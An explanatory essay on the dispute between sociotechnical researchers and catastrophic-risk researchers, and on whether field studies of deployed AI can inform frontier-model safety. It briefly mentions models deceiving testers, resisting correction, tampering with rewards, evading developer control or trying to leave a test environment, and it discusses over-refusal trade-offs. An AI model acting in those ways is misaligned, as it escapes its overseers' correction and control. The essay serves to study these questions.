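# What field studies of deployed AI can tell us about catastrophic AI risk

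## Two research communities and the question between them

Field studies of deployed AI examine AI systems in actual use. Researchers go to a hospital, workplace or public agency, or work from its records, and use observation, interviews or on-site experiments to learn what a system does there and what people do with it. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI will cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. Many people who work on one of these subjects have little contact with those who work on the other. They disagree about how much watching today's systems can teach anyone about a disaster that has not happened.

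### What each community does

Data & Society, an American research institute, is one of the organisations that study AI in use. Its annotated reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), starts from the premise that a technology's safety in the real world depends on its design together with "organizational bureaucracy, human labor, social conventions, and power". Researchers who take this sociotechnical approach analyse a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one unit.

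AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates algorithmic systems, does similar work in Europe. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) lists some of it. The organisation's staff studied language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. They also investigate how new data centres affect the towns where they are built, the living conditions of workers who help to train AI, and people's experiences of algorithmic discrimination. The election study shows why it can be useful to study AI where it is used, since a general test of a chatbot's safeguards would be unlikely to include the names of candidates for a German state parliament.

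The other community studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. (Californian law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computational operations in training, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.) Researchers in this community work at the companies that build these models, at independent testing organisations and at government institutes. They worry about people using such a model to cause harm, and about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.

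Their main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, usually outside the setting where people will use it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), an account of the field by two philosophers, describes how these evaluations work. Evaluators run a model on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that allows comparison between models, or they build a test for one danger, such as whether the model will give instructions for synthesising a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, a tester writes down what an ill-intentioned user wants, knows and can do, then plays that user. As models act more on their own, evaluators also test whether they pursue goals across a range of scenarios. Many researchers doubt that behaviour alone can establish safety, since a model might deceive its testers, so some also study its internal computations.

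Both groups use the vocabulary of safety engineering, but not always with the same meanings. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and it becomes a risk once someone or something is exposed to it. In this sense, a model that can write a working cyberattack is a hazard even on a disconnected computer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, describe hazard identification as finding cases in which a system's deployment leads to unwanted outcomes. Deployment means using an AI system in a real setting, whether or not its maker has released it to the public. By their description, an engineer looking for hazards is studying a system already in use, while an evaluator who finds a dangerous skill in a laboratory believes she has found a hazard before deployment.

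### What counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. All of this harm must come from a single incident, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and the model must have played one of a few listed parts in it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises these as helping someone to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's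 control. The definition excludes harm from publicly available information and harm to which the model made no material contribution.

The figure of 50 has no deep justification. An earlier draft of the bill, which the California Assembly also analysed, set the line at more than 100 people. New York's legislators also began at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They then adopted California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

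Three features of this definition matter for the dispute. Its threshold of fifty casualties is fewer people than an airliner carries, so someone can take catastrophic risk in the legal sense seriously and still think human extinction by AI is a fantasy. It counts only single incidents, which leaves out harm that builds up through many small events. And California's law covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a company can legally create a catastrophic risk by building a model or keeping it on its servers.

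### How the dispute took shape in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Another group of researchers who worked on the social dangers of AI objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and neglected harms the industry was already causing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary*).

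A shorter statement followed two months later. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers added that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt. The charge that they ignored present harms is therefore not quite fair, though critics could fairly say that the press release gave those harms only one sentence and the statement did not mention them.

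Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded in the journal *Science* with an article titled "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". According to *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, on his laboratory's website, Lazar opposed a narrow technical approach and called for work that considers the risks of an AI system within the larger social systems around it. According to Data & Society's summary of the article, which stresses accountability, technical work alone cannot settle what companies owe the public or how governments should govern a technology that may transform society. Lazar and Nelson were asking for broader safety research, not dismissing the subject.

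The dispute reached governments in the autumn, when the United Kingdom invited ministers and company executives to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reported their complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The signatories also called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, according to a passage reproduced by UNI Global Union, a union federation that signed the letter.

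Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They mentioned housing, employment and justice, and called fairness, privacy and mitigating bias "critically important". But they reserved the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" for the most capable models, and their joint agenda focused on frontier risk. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, challenged this emphasis in remarks made at the time of the summit. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes her asking whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake images does not face something "existential for her".

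Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, objected even to this broader use of "safety". In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argued that the word itself was the problem, however many harms politicians included under it. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. Harry Truman's administration had promised Black Americans protection from mob attacks as a "right to safety" from "lawless violence". Murakawa holds that this made lawful violence by the police look legitimate and turned a demand for equality into a programme for modernising police forces. Chen expected something similar for AI. Activists would win audits, evaluations and reporting rules, but lose the chance to challenge the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable. This is an argument by analogy, and Chen offers no evidence that it had happened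 yet in AI policy. His objection differs from Lazar and Nelson's because a broader definition of safety would not address it.

### How deep the division goes

The day after Chen's article appeared, safety researchers met with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics at a Stanford University workshop, recorded in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Some safety researchers already took a sociotechnical view. David Krueger, whose concern is human extinction, begins a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety* by saying that safety "is not purely a technical problem". Safety is expensive, and it is a common good in which no single company has enough reason to invest.

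Bristow and colleagues go further and call the two camps stereotypes. They point out that people in both want stronger regulation, distrust companies' commitment to responsibility and worry about design flaws that will be hard to undo later. They do find a fundamental disagreement about probability. People on the safety side tend to think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People on the ethics side think this is impossible, or that its chance in the foreseeable future is negligible. Many of the quarrels about money, urgency and good faith follow from this disagreement. Values also play a part, since someone who gives priority to the worst-off will rank the same harms differently from someone who adds up benefits over everybody, including future people.

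### Redrawing the field in 2025

Harding and Kirk-Giannini tried to remove the division by redefining the field. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They mainly object to defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely what was in its training text, so a field that studies only the instructions misses the common cause. They also argue that funders and officials will prevent more harm if they rank projects purely by how much harm each would prevent than if they set some aside in advance because the harm is too ordinary or too near-term.

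One worry is that work on catastrophes would be neglected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it had more merit, though they suspect that it often would not. Their reply is right if people can compare merit across the two kinds of work, which it takes for granted. But they also observe that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist, so judges who reward what they can assess will tend to favour present harms, however large the future ones are. A practical argument for keeping extinction in front is that it focuses attention and funding. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, answers that visible short-term benefits can make long-term spending easier to defend.

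*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveys the mainly peer-reviewed literature to establish what the field already includes, as opposed to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it should include. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large research databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", followed citations from 11 influential papers, and screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383. They then sorted these into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest, which they labelled undesirable behaviour, held the papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with the few that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological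 safety, and that the published record does not fit the view that it is mainly about extinction.

The count is useful against that story, but less useful for learning about field studies. Many machine learning engineers who would not call themselves safety researchers use the word "robust", which probably inflates the largest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search on 1 November 2023, and they acknowledge that they missed most unreviewed preprints and the online forums where much of the work on misalignment appears. They also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one narrow domain of application, which is sensible for a review of general methods but would remove many studies of one system in one hospital.

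Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch wrote more combatively. They say they take long-term risks seriously but refuse to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level ability across the board, the sole focus. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. When even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, they argue, the result outweighs any present injustice. The 1 per cent also comes from polling experts about something that has never occurred, not from a frequency observed over repeated trials. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations favour short causal chains over long ones. In one long chain, human rights violations might erode democracy, a weakened democracy might fail to coordinate, and a society that cannot coordinate might be unable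 to meet an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they grant that showing a bias against it would take empirical research.

The criticism has force against longtermism, but much less against a government tester who wants to know whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, because caring about 50 deaths next year doesn't require counting future generations.

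### Three questions

Arguments about labels, funding and motives will not settle whether field studies can inform anyone about catastrophe. Three narrower questions might.

One disagreement is about where the risk comes from. If danger arises only when a system meets its users and institutions, tests on an isolated model don't measure it, and researchers have to study the system where it is deployed. But if a model's capabilities alone can make it dangerous, waiting for field evidence may mean waiting until an accident has happened.

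Another question is whether a finding about one system or setting holds for another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that anyone who justifies experiments on present models by their value for future ones must also assume that the two are alike in the ways that matter. They doubt that this can be judged in general, since a way of supervising models that only write text may or may not work on models of another kind. Laboratory researchers need this assumption as much as anyone else. A field researcher who reasons from a welfare agency's scoring software to an autonomous frontier agent is comparing less similar systems, though the difference may matter less when the finding is about the officials rather than the software.

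The last question is whether the two communities can share methods, and people can agree on this without settling the others. Someone who thinks that catastrophe will come from a misaligned model may still want an observer in the room when a laboratory's staff decide to ignore a warning. Someone who thinks extinction talk is a distraction may still need an evaluator's tests, as AlgorithmWatch's staff needed very similar ones when they used a list of local candidates to check a chatbot's safeguards.

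## What "sociotechnical" means

The word "sociotechnical" was more than seventy years old and already had several meanings when Lazar and Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a Data & Society brief of May 2024, Chen and Metcalf complain that the word has become vague as it has spread. Officials leave it undefined or use it to mean only that technology and society interact, which Chen and Metcalf call accurate but banal. Some companies use it for algorithmic harms and the practices that are supposed to prevent them. Five uses matter for the dispute over catastrophic risk, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

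### The coal mines

The word comes from research on British coal mining. In the unmechanised pits, small groups of men dug coal from short faces, doing every job in the cycle themselves with little supervision. Mechanisation replaced this with the longwall method, in which dozens of men worked along one long face over three shifts, each doing a single task. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces the idea of a socio-technical system to a 1951 study of this change by the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, both of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a summary of the study by the podcast Talking About Organizations, Trist and Bamforth found that the men, now far apart and on different shifts, lost sight of the job as a whole. Morale fell, groups blamed each other, and managers who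 could no longer see the whole operation added layers of supervision.

In Chen and Metcalf's version of this story, a mine owner came to the institute because new machines were not delivering the expected output. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, remembers it differently. The state owned the mines by then, and the idea came from a success. Around 1949 Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had organised themselves into groups that swapped jobs and shifts. They had brought back the self-government of the old pits while using more advanced equipment, and they had high output and few accidents. The regional coal board feared that its managers would lose authority if such groups spread, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of Haighmoor in the 1951 article. People now mostly use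 the word in stories about technology going wrong. Trist drew a more hopeful lesson, that engineers had been wrong to assume each machine allows only one way of organising the people who work with it.

The Tavistock group later tested this in the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid for one task. On the composite face, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through the jobs and shifts, and divided their pay equally. The conventional groups had little reason to care what they left for the next shift. The men who shovelled out the coal often failed to finish, and managers then paid the next group extra to clear it. About a quarter of all working time on that face went on work that one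 group had made for another.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The tonnage figures overstate the composite team's advantage because its coal was thicker, so the researchers also estimated what each face could have produced. The 78 per cent for the conventional face already allows for its poorer haulage. They warned that a single pair of faces could show the direction of the difference but not its size. Trist's 1981 summary of the Durham work omitted this warning and reported that the composite face produced 25 per cent more than a face "similar in every respect" except its organisation. A second comparison,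 between two composite teams on adjacent faces, was consistent with the first. When the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team whose members mostly kept to their own jobs and barely changed in the team that rotated freely.

Trist concluded from this research that work and machinery should be designed together. A designer can change both people's roles and the equipment, and output and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit. One way to improve the fit is to train each worker in several skills, so that the group can respond in more ways when something goes wrong.

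For catastrophic risk, the most interesting figures in the table are those for accidents. The composite team lost fewer than half as many shifts to injury, with the same machinery. Two companies that run the same frontier model could likewise face different chances of a serious accident, for example if one divides the work so that the people who train the model have no stake in the problems they leave for the people who monitor it. But catastrophes, unlike injuries, are too rare to compare by counting them. The coal-cutter also did much the same thing every day, and a frontier model may not. Trist wrote that technological change can alter a society's "chances of survival", but the Durham measurements come from work groups.

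Changing the groups was also harder than studying them. In an American mine in the 1970s, an experimental section achieved similar gains in output and safety. But the attempt to extend the experiment to the whole mine split the union, because men outside the section resented the privileges of the men in it.

### Technology as something people shape

Scholars of science and technology later took up the word, usually without the hyphen, and asked a different question. The Tavistock researchers had wanted workplaces to run better, while Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch engineer and sociologist, wanted to know why a technology ends up in one form and not another. In his history of the bicycle, as Chen and Metcalf summarise it, cycling gave women new freedom, some designers tried to limit it, and such pressures helped decide which designs survived. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, applied similar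 thinking to states. Her term "sociotechnical imaginaries" describes the visions of a good technological future that a nation gathers around and its government then supports through policy. Chen and Metcalf see such visions behind the different approaches to AI in the United States, the European Union and China.

On this view, an uncontrollable AI would result from decisions by companies to build it, investors to fund it and governments to permit it, so anyone who studies those decisions is studying where the danger comes from. Forecasts of catastrophe also become a subject of research, because a shared belief that superintelligence is inevitable can attract money and discourage regulation whether or not it is true. But the social origin of a fear is not evidence against it, since the fear of nuclear war also had a social history and the missiles were real. Chen and Metcalf themselves point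 out that the "social construction" of science does not mean that scientists make up what they know.

### Safety as control

System-safety engineers, who try to prevent accidents in complex machinery such as aircraft, use the term more precisely. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from interactions among a system's components, including people, procedures and infrastructure, and cannot be found in any one of them. For example, a plant can explode even though its pump and alarm both work as specified, because the alarm sounds in a room that nobody staffs at night.

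Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Engineers decide what the parts must never do, alone or together, and then enforce those constraints. Accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of safety-related constraints" during a system's development and design as well as its operation. (Engineers have turned this idea into a method of hazard analysis, which could serve both camps.)

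Dobbe and colleagues use this to criticise value alignment, the project of building AI systems that learn what people want. The project assumes that a description of human values exists and that a machine can discover it. They argue that it fails to distinguish ordinary uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, from cases where people have never agreed on a standard, so there is nothing to learn. For example, more data cannot settle whether it is worse for a welfare agency's software to miss a fraud or to accuse an honest claimant. People have to decide that, and Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give the people a system affects a channel for objecting to its design.

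Of the five senses, this one is the most useful for thinking about catastrophic risk. It comes from industries where even a single accident may be unacceptable, and its constraints cover development. A laboratory that fails to enforce its rules for a model in training already has a safety problem in Leveson's sense, before any customer has used the model. The argument about missing standards has less force for extreme harms. People disagree far more about fair welfare scoring than about whether a chatbot should help spread a pathogen, although they will still disagree about how small the chance of such help must be.

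### The American government's definition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In it, NIST wrote that "AI systems are inherently socio-technical in nature", a sentence that Chen and Metcalf quote as an example of the word's spread. NIST explained that human behaviour and the workings of society influence these systems, and that risks can come from technical features combined with how people use a system, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and where it is deployed.

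This definition is sound, but it applies to a spam filter as much as to a frontier model, so it doesn't help an official decide which systems need a field study and which need a laboratory test. NIST uses it mainly to add to the list of things a risk manager has to check. For instance, it warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that appear in real use. But in the same document, NIST advises organisations to halt both development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage them, so it evidently did not take "socio-technical" to mean that danger begins at release.

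### Laboratories and the leftover problems

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out within four years how to keep AI systems much smarter than people acting as people intend. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, gave it the machine-learning problem. They mentioned related sociotechnical problems separately, and said the company was consulting experts from other disciplines on those. In this usage, "sociotechnical" describes the problems left over once engineers have separated out the technical one. This is nearly the opposite of the Tavistock sense, in which separating out the technical problem was the mistake.

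Chen and Metcalf cite the announcement as one of several examples of laboratories using the word. They add that, on a cynical view, some technologists use it to dismiss social problems that they don't consider engineers' responsibility. They don't show that OpenAI did this, and dividing the work doesn't mean denying that the other half matters. Somebody has to work out how to supervise a system that is more capable than its supervisor, and an ethnographer in a hospital can't do that. The Durham research does suggest that such a division might go wrong at the handovers, where the conventional miners had trouble even though they were competent at their own tasks.

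Academic researchers divide the subject in a similar way. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared three fields of AI research and found that each had its own idea of sociotechnical risk. AI safety researchers focused on extinction, machine learning fairness researchers on inequality, and researchers who design robots and vehicles to work around people on accidents. Each field had a technical response, such as a mathematical criterion of fairness, or a guarantee that a car will stay within safe limits when another driver does something unexpected. Andrus and colleagues objected that each field had described the social problem in a form its own tools could handle. They thought AI safety in particular was too narrow, because it considered society only where humanity's survival was at stake. Their scheme still counts extinction as a sociotechnical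 risk, so the term itself is not a reason to exclude it.

### A method, not a list of issues

Chen and Metcalf propose to clarify the word "sociotechnical" by using it for a way of working. To treat AI as a sociotechnical system, they write, is to use "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context". They do not use the term for a set of issues such as bias or working conditions, or as a synonym for "messy", "ethical" or "woke". If they are right, adjusting an algorithm until its error rates match across groups is not sociotechnical research, even though it addresses bias. A researcher studying a cyberattack by an AI agent would be doing sociotechnical work if they investigated who had set up the agent's permissions and what the staff on duty thought it was doing.

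They give policymakers three questions to start from: what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what power inequalities are at play. Unlike the first two, the third presupposes part of its answer, that inequalities exist and matter. That is usually a safe assumption, but someone who begins with it has already decided part of what they will find.

Their clearest example is Sepsis Watch, a programme at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help clinicians identify and treat sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. A test of the model alone would run it on patients' records and count the cases caught, the cases missed and the false alarms. Madeleine Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the programme for Data & Society, looked at what happened among the staff. The designers had built the programme around doctors' authority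 to diagnose, but nurses and medical technicians did most of the work of dealing with the tool and interpreting its output. The tool changed routines, upset hierarchies and broke unspoken rules, and the staff had to invent new ways of communicating before it was useful, work that Elish and Watkins call "repair".

No benchmark could have found this, because the records of past patients contain nothing about how nurses and doctors will behave once the tool arrives. A good test score also doesn't guarantee good results in practice, since another hospital could install the same model with too few nurses, or with nurses whom doctors ignore, and get much worse results.

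As Chen and Metcalf report it, though, the study does not show how much of the benefit came from the nurses rather than the model. That would take a comparison like the one between the two coal faces. An observer on the ward also would not easily notice a patient whom both the model and the staff had missed, so the hospital needs the test to find such patients. A laboratory that uses software to flag an AI agent trying to leave its test environment would likewise need both testing and observation. Evaluators can measure how often the software is right, but somebody has to watch people at work to learn whether the person on duty reads the alert and is allowed to stop the run.

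### The abstraction traps

Engineers make large problems manageable by abstraction, which means ignoring everything except the inputs and outputs of the part they are working on. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues, describes five ways this goes wrong, which it calls traps. The paper is about fairness, but the traps apply to safety as well.

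Designers fall into the framing trap when they draw the boundary of the system too tightly. Chen and Metcalf describe a case that fits. OpenAI needed labelled examples of toxic language to stop its GPT-3 model from producing it, and hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to supply them. A developer who looked only at the chatbot's output would have seen an improvement, but would have missed the poorly paid labellers who read descriptions of sexual abuse so that users did not have to.

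The portability trap is moving a tool from a setting it suits to one it doesn't, as a hospital would if it copied Sepsis Watch without Duke's nurses. The formalism trap is using a formula in place of a concept whose meaning people still contest. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions, some of which cannot hold at the same time, and designers can't use mathematics to choose between them. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the organisation that receives it, including what its members value. The designers of Sepsis Watch fell into this trap when they left the nurses out.

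The last is solutionism, the failure to ask whether technology is the answer at all. Chen and Metcalf give the example of a 2016 American law that required home health aides working under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracked their location and activities. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste. Much of an aide's work, however, doesn't divide into tasks that an app can log, and the aides found the app burdensome and felt surveilled. Better software might have annoyed them less, but it would have left open whether monitoring was what American home care needed.

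The framing trap is probably the most important one for tests of frontier models. An evaluator who tests a model without the tools and internet access that users will give it may underestimate the danger. One who finds that a model can recite a correct laboratory protocol may overestimate it, if the people who would misuse the model lack the skill to carry the protocol out. For field researchers the portability trap is the most serious, because what they learn about a benefits office in one country may not hold in another, let alone for an autonomous agent. Andrus and colleagues argue that avoiding the traps is not enough, because researchers can do so skilfully and still never examine the assumptions about risk they started with.

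### A weak thesis and a strong one

All five uses draw on two claims that people rarely separate. The weak thesis is that context, meaning the people, organisations and rules around an AI system, always affects how much harm the system does. The strong thesis is that no risk exists apart from context, so a model can be dangerous only in combination with particular people in a particular place.

The coal-face research supports the weak thesis but not the strong one. Reorganising the men made the face less dangerous, but even the composite team lost 3.2 per cent of its shifts to accidents.

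System safety is harder to place. If safety is a property of the whole system, nobody can declare a model safe by examining the model alone. People sometimes take this for the strong thesis, but it is compatible with the weak one, because examining a model can still show that it needs safeguards. The contents of a chlorine tank, for example, are enough to show that someone needs to look after it, even though nobody can call the tank safe without knowing who does. Lazar and Nelson's sentence in *Science*, "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI", is also compatible with the weak thesis, because it is a claim about remedies.

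Part of the strong thesis is true by definition. If a hazard becomes a risk only through exposure, then a model to which nothing is exposed poses no risk. The disagreement is about how much we can learn about the hazard without knowing the setting, and that varies between systems. A welfare agency's risk score can lead to a helpful visit or to the loss of a family's income, depending on what officials do with it, so we learn little about harm by testing the score alone. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous almost anywhere a hostile person can reach it, so we learn a good deal by testing it. The weak thesis is compatible with both cases. To find out how much depends on the setting, researchers would have to hold the technology fixed and vary the organisation, as the Tavistock group did, and then hold the organisation fixed and vary the technology.

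Chen and Metcalf lean towards both claims. They write that technology and society are "inextricable", which sounds like the strong thesis, but they also say that technical analysis is necessary and that their own analysis complements it. In a footnote they concede that scholars of science and technology are right to regard a system as sociotechnical even inside the laboratory, but they keep the distinction between before and after deployment because it is useful to regulators. If a laboratory is a social setting, with staff, network connections and deadlines, then a model being tested there is already in a context, and even someone who accepts the strong thesis has no grounds for saying that it cannot do harm before release.

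## Can an AI system be dangerous before it is deployed?

In their March 2024 newsletter article *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying how it will be used and in what context. This is close to the strong thesis, the claim that no risk exists apart from context. If the strong thesis holds without exception, a model that nobody has deployed cannot be dangerous.

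### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They observe that the harm a piece of text does usually depends on things outside the text, such as who receives it and what comes with it. A model has only the information that its user supplies, and a user with bad intentions can leave out whatever would give them away. The model often can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has to answer both or refuse both. Refusing both would block a great deal of legitimate work, more than anyone would accept. Developers therefore can't make the model itself safe against misuse and have to put most of the defences elsewhere.

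Phishing is their clearest example. In their own small tests, language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to one person. Such an email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, but the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write all emails, including ordinary marketing.

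They make a similar case about pathogens. A would-be bioterrorist can already find out on the internet how to create a pathogen, they say, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result. They add that most of the questions a person would ask along the way concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering. Researchers can test the claim about the hard parts, for example in the laboratory trial with biology novices described in a later section.

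Even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They conclude that defenders should concentrate on the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that host models can also review an account's past activity. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine and perhaps an actual attack to compare them with.

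The argument depends heavily on how much legitimate use is lost when a model refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception, because they thought a model could refuse to make them. A reader pointed out that a model doesn't know whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images. They accepted the correction, but added that refusing all such images is worthwhile, and many developers do it, whereas refusing to write emails is not. By the same reasoning, a developer could refuse detailed help with modifying dangerous pathogens, if few legitimate users would miss it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that would reduce the loss further by sorting a model's outputs into categories and checking whether the user has the credentials for each one. A biologist with the right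 credentials would get an answer that a user without them would not.

The argument shows that a model can't separate good uses from bad uses of an ability it has, but it doesn't apply to abilities the model lacks. A model that cannot find flaws in software can't help a hacker find them, whatever the context. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents one way for developers to limit a model's abilities, which is to filter dangerous material out of the text on which it first trains. The aim is a safeguard that survives tampering, which matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them. Someone who already had the filtered material could presumably still give it to the model. But the lack of knowledge would stay with the model from one setting to the next, which is what people usually mean by a property of a model.

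Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on tests of what a model can do, carried out before anyone is harmed. They say that red-teaming will always show that a model can be misused, so evaluators should use it to find out what the best models now let attackers do. If an AI system could automate a whole attack, from scanning someone's social media profiles to taking over an account and hiding the traces, they would want defenders to know early. So they accept that evaluators can recognise a hazard in advance, and their main objection is to the claim that developers can remove it by adjusting the model.

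They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. In early 2024, they and their colleagues judged that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate imagery. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for each new generation of models.

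### The best place for a safeguard

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He agrees with several of their points but objects to the blanket statement. In his view, safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. At other times it makes more sense to intervene on the surrounding system or the place of use, and it takes skill to work out which.

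Later technical work fits this view. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts controls into three layers: the training data, the model's internal workings, and the checks on its inputs, outputs and actions after deployment. Each layer fails in its own way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them.

O'Keefe's position is sensible, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since they say that aligning models is not useless. But it concerns remedies, and the best place for a remedy need not be where the danger comes from. Car makers fit seat belts although drivers cause most crashes. Likewise, a developer might find that the cheapest protection against phishing is an email filter and the cheapest protection against a stolen model is better server security, without settling whether either model was dangerous beforehand.

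### Harm during development

The debate so far assumes a finished model and a user outside the company. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, questioned this assumption a year before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a common type of proposal in which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits most products, since a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa thinks it fails for advanced AI, for two reasons.

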